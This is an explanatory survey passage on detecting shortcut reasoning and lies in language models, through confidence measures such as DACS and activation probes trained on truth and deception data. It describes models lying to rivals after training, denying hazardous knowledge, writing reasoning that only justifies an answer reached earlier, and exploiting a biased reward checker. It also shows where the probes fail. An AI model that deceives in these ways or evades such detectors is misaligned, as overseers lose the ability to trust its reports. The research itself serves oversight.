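Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, but the text may not reflect how they reached the answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each reasoning step, made them answer immediately, and measured their confidence. High confidence after the first few steps suggests that the later steps only justify an answer the model had already reached.

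The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. The first was an explicit hint that a Stanford professor believed a particular answer was correct, which it was. The second was an implicit hint, with models trained on maths questions whose index number was the answer. The third was a biased reward, with models trained using a checker that also accepted any number divisible by 5. With either hint, an answer counted as shortcut reasoning if the model got it right with the hint but failed without it. With the biased reward, an answer counted if only the faulty checker accepted it.

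Their own confidence measure, DACS, uses the probabilities $p_i$ of all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at the point where the answer begins:

$$C = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The negative entropy of the token probabilities is 0 when one token is certain, −0.13 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, and −2.30 when ten tokens are equally likely. The detector uses the area under the curve of this value over the course of the reasoning. The table compares DACS with other measures by AUROC for detecting shortcut reasoning.

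| Confidence measure | Maths: explicit hint | Maths: implicit hint | Maths: biased reward | Code: explicit hint | Code: implicit hint | Code: biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACS | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood of the correct answer | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
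| Model's choice between "pass" and "not pass" | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Confidence score stated by the model | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

DACS and agreement among sampled answers worked in every setting, though less well on code, where answers are longer. DACS needs no sampling and was about 15 times as fast as an existing detector that does. Across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, DACS had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.95 on maths and 0.63 to 0.80 on code. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that judged only the written reasoning, scored between 0.22 and 0.66. If half of the answers used a shortcut, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67, so DACS may have little practical value where it scored lowest.

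Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is unreliable for this purpose. Models usually reported lower confidence when they used a shortcut, which they interpret as a form of deception. In the hint settings, a simpler explanation may be that the shortcut questions are harder, since by definition the model fails them without the hint. Reversing the score would also turn an AUROC of 0.14 into 0.86, better than DACS in that setting. But the direction varies between settings, so a user who does not know the shortcut cannot tell which way to read the score.

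Early confidence can also be justified, because a model may be able to answer an easy question before it writes any steps. The maths test didn't cover this case, since it included only challenging questions. Choosing the threshold for an F1 score also required validation examples of known shortcut reasoning.

### What still needs gold labels

Without concept labels, edits can still test whether confidence changes when a known shortcut changes and the concept does not. They cannot establish that the confidence is correct. Suppose a classifier uses only the look of the lung from the Bayes example but reports 0.99 for suspicious lungs and 0.01 for clear ones. Editing drains would not change its confidence, but it would be right only 67% of the time at 99% confidence, an ECE of 0.32. Detecting this miscalibration requires gold labels, as does checking that the lung stayed the same in a sample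 of edited images.

Disagreement, confidence by layer and early commitment are better suited to choosing which cases to label. Disagreement can point to a problem even when nobody suspects the shortcut, but it does not identify the cause. None of the three can rule out shortcut reliance, since a shared shortcut can produce agreement and a shortcut may not raise confidence unusually early. Cases chosen for a high signal are unrepresentative, so an ECE computed on them does not apply to the classifier's ordinary inputs. Estimating the ECE for ordinary inputs also requires gold labels for a random sample, and measuring the damage from a shortcut requires enough labelled cases where the shortcut and the concept conflict.

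## Probes for truth and lying in language models

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations, the numbers it computes for each token, contain enough information to identify the true one. Researchers therefore train classifiers called probes on these activations to try to catch errors and lies that the text does not reveal. Like any classifier, a probe can base its confidence on shortcut features.

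### From activations to a probability

To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements labelled true or false and record the activation vector $h$ at one layer, often at the last token. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the log loss. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5, the probe gives the statement a 0.82 probability of being true. A lie detector has the same form but is trained on answers labelled honest or dishonest. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The resulting scores rank statements but are not probabilities fitted to data.

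*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a linear classifier could separate true from false statements in the early to middle layers, but less well in later ones. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model was unable to tell true from false.

### Truth, belief and intent

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model believes the capital is Canberra, and deception also requires an intent to mislead. Anyone can check whether the statement is false, but researchers have to infer the belief from the model's behaviour, and the intent is even harder to establish.

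Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the MASK benchmark, in which the model first answers a neutral question and then faces pressure to give a wrong answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, sampled five answers from the model acting as an ordinary assistant and treated a consistent answer as its "default belief". They counted any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if the model is playing a character at the user's request, so their definition leaves out intent.

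They also discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. Truth and default belief therefore agree on every question in their data, so their scores cannot show which one a probe tracks.

### A stress test with role-play

In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*, each with about 100 yes-or-no questions. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered every question once as an assistant and once in character. The researchers kept the questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character, which gave 8,916 responses.

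In this set-up, a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. A second version therefore places both answers after the character prompt. Three further tests each set truth against one suspected shortcut:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
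- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, as in "(13)", and the wrong one obeys it, as in "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama 3.3 70B. In the last three columns, a probe that follows the shortcut would score near 0. The second row shows the first probe after the researchers adapted it to chat.

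| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
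| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

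The probes that dropped most under a shared prompt were trained on data in which the prompt revealed the label. Two probes were trained on true scientific facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Both classes used the same facts, so only the instructions distinguished them. One of these probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The "Did you lie?" probe, whose training answers also came from honest and deceptive instructions, fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

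The probe trained on two answers to the same prompt barely changed. But its honest training answers repeated information from the prompt and its dishonest ones contradicted that information, so honesty always coincided with agreement with the prompt. This may be why the probe scored 0.03 on the compliance test.

Von Klinski and colleagues think these shortcuts explain at least part of the failure on role-play, but the shortcuts and the failure are only loosely related. The two earlier probes that did best with a shared prompt scored only 0.03 and 0.11 on compliance. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three shortcut tests but scored 0.17 with a shared prompt. The researchers conclude that other shortcuts probably remain.

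Their own probe was trained on simple statements and on questions where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct, so truth often conflicted with the instruction. Since they designed this data to remove the suspected shortcuts, the perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The role-play results are better evidence, because the training data included none of the characters and the probe still scored 0.90 or above on all three models.

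### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such conflicting examples. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The model answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone does not reveal which bit the model reported.

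Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the secret bit using only ally trials. In these trials, the secret bit is always the requested answer, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same labels and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials, the requested answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Reversing all the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so for the same probe

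$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{requested}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for lying to rivals until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged 0.006 for the truth on rival trials over three training runs, and 0.994 for the requested answer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

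The comparison shows that the truth was still recoverable, but not how much of the gain came from separating the two labels, because the second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples. Aliasing does not always reverse the ranking. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.82 and 0.97 for the truth.

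Checking calibration on ally trials would not expose the problem. Suppose a probe predicts the bit with 99% confidence and is right on 99% of ally trials. If it tracks the requested answer instead of the bit, it will be right on only 1% of rival trials at the same confidence, so its ECE will rise from 0 to 0.98. An X-ray test set without conflicting examples would also fail to expose a shortcut.

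Researchers who retrain a probe for each new prompt, without a fixed probe for comparison, could also mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu compared retrained probes with one fixed probe on 14 versions of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. On one version, both probes were right on every ally trial, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.08 and the fixed one 0.99.

Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may only have detected a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore made Gemma work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, it could be decoded by layer 4. This suggests that the probe used the result of a computation, although no model in this version lied reliably. The remedy also requires labelled examples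 of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

### Different lies and few examples

A probe trained on labelled lies may still fail on lies of another kind. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. No type of training lie was best across all the tests, and a mixture of all three was never best. At the earlier of the two layers tested, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting lies about whether the model was human, and training on omissions worked best for detecting false denials of hazardous knowledge. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact order matters little.

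Five kinds of probe trained only on fabrications scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the false denials, far below chance. A probe trained on half of these denials and tested on the other half scored about 0.95, though it used activations from a follow-up question. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that fabrications and false denials have opposite internal representations. The low scores could also arise if the probes had learned to detect compliance. Safety training encourages a model to withhold hazardous knowledge, so such probes would rate a false denial as honest.

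Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how to train probes when only a few known lies are available. With 1 to 10 dishonest examples from MASK, training on 340 honest examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average. With 50 to 150, the gain shrank to 0.007. On the similar task of spam detection, doubling the number of positive examples with text from another language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

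These gains do not remove aliasing. If the only three known lies all come from tax questions, a detector of tax questions fits them perfectly. Honest answers about tax would expose the mistake, but even a thousand honest answers about other subjects would not.

### Predicting errors from the question

Correctness probes are trained on answers that researchers have checked, and they predict whether a model's answer will be right, often before the model writes it. But the question's topic may be enough to predict this. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested this with ParaRel, a set of factual questions. A probe on Llama-3-8B predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.89. A small text encoder reached 0.83 from the question alone.

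Llama was much more accurate in some subject areas than in others, so recognising the subject was a useful shortcut. When the training and test questions came from different areas, the probe fell to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58. The gap between them widened from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that the probe also used some information about Llama's knowledge. But Llama's ordinary confidence in a one-word answer did slightly better than the probe on the same test, at 0.73.

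Dates can be a shortcut too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that if a test combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict errors by detecting recent years. It recommends comparing every probe with a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as its length, date and keywords.

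A stronger comparison uses another language model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that these predicted a model's errors about as well as the model's own activations did, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none on maths questions.

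A probe can also track the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether their own answers were correct. Lu built probes from answers labelled only by correctness, using either maths or film questions, and tested them on the other subject. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

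This behaviour could be useful in a lie detector, which should follow the model's belief, but it is a serious flaw in an error detector, because the probe will miss mistakes that the model is sure about. Lu selected questions with both right and wrong answers and confident self-judgements, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

Different kinds of error can require different probes. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected deliberately inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but performed at or near chance when predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

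### Where probes generalised

The evidence for probes is strongest where researchers controlled for likely shortcuts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether conclusions followed from given premises. Each false conclusion differed from the true one by a single change of meaning. A probe scored 0.96 on logical structures absent from its training data, and 0.90 when the false conclusion used essentially the same words as the true one in a different order.

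*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 from prompt length alone. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also found a correctness signal after controlling for confounders, and the signal was strongest near the middle of the network.

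In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions. The average AUROC was 0.78 on new questions in the same textbook style. It fell by only 0.03 when they tested the probes on medical specialties absent from training, and by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions as clinical notes, patient questions or casual messages.

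Changing the exam lowered the AUROC more, by 0.12 on one collection and by 0.21 on another, MedMCQA. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the original exam's format did not help. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from differences in how the exam writers chose wrong answers, though they did not test this directly. If so, the probes partly learned how one exam's writers choose wrong answers.

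Jayabahu cites a more encouraging result for deception, in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception. But one probe that failed under a shared character prompt was trained in the same way, so its earlier success may have depended on differences between the honest and deceptive contexts.

### Ranking is not calibration

Almost all these results are AUROCs, which depend only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives every true statement 0.02 and every false one 0.01 has an AUROC of 1, but its scores are useless as probabilities. In the tests by Moustafa and colleagues, one probe had an AUROC of 0.62 on one set of lies but scored almost none of them above the usual threshold of 0.5.

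In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the model's own answers show the same problem. It answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of them false, so its accuracy was 50%. But the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold on this difference raised accuracy to 81% without a probe. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe improved on the logits' AUROC by less than 0.01.

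Mishra and colleagues, among the few to measure probes' calibration, found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 across four models and four writing styles. The probes' average accuracy on textbook-style questions was 70%. A probe with that accuracy that was always certain would have an ECE of 0.30, so the probes must have been extremely overconfident. Refitting the scores with a logistic curve (Platt scaling) reduced the average ECE to 0.135, but this figure was computed on only about 100 statements per condition, in ten bins. Even a perfectly calibrated probe could have an ECE of around 0.1 on so few statements, so much of the remaining error may be noise.

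*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports calibration, but for probes that detect conversations with serious consequences rather than lies. The probabilities were mostly too low, and calibration varied between datasets. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, so even good calibration would only have meant agreement with GPT-4o.

The studies by von Klinski, Jayabahu, Moustafa, and Tyagi and Heimersheim do not report whether a probe's probability of lying matches how often the model lies. The two can differ greatly when lies are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave honest and dishonest answers equal total weight when training their linear probes, and tested the probes on equal numbers of each. Suppose such a probe is calibrated on the balanced test set and gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being dishonest, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one answer in 1,000 is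 dishonest in use, Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.
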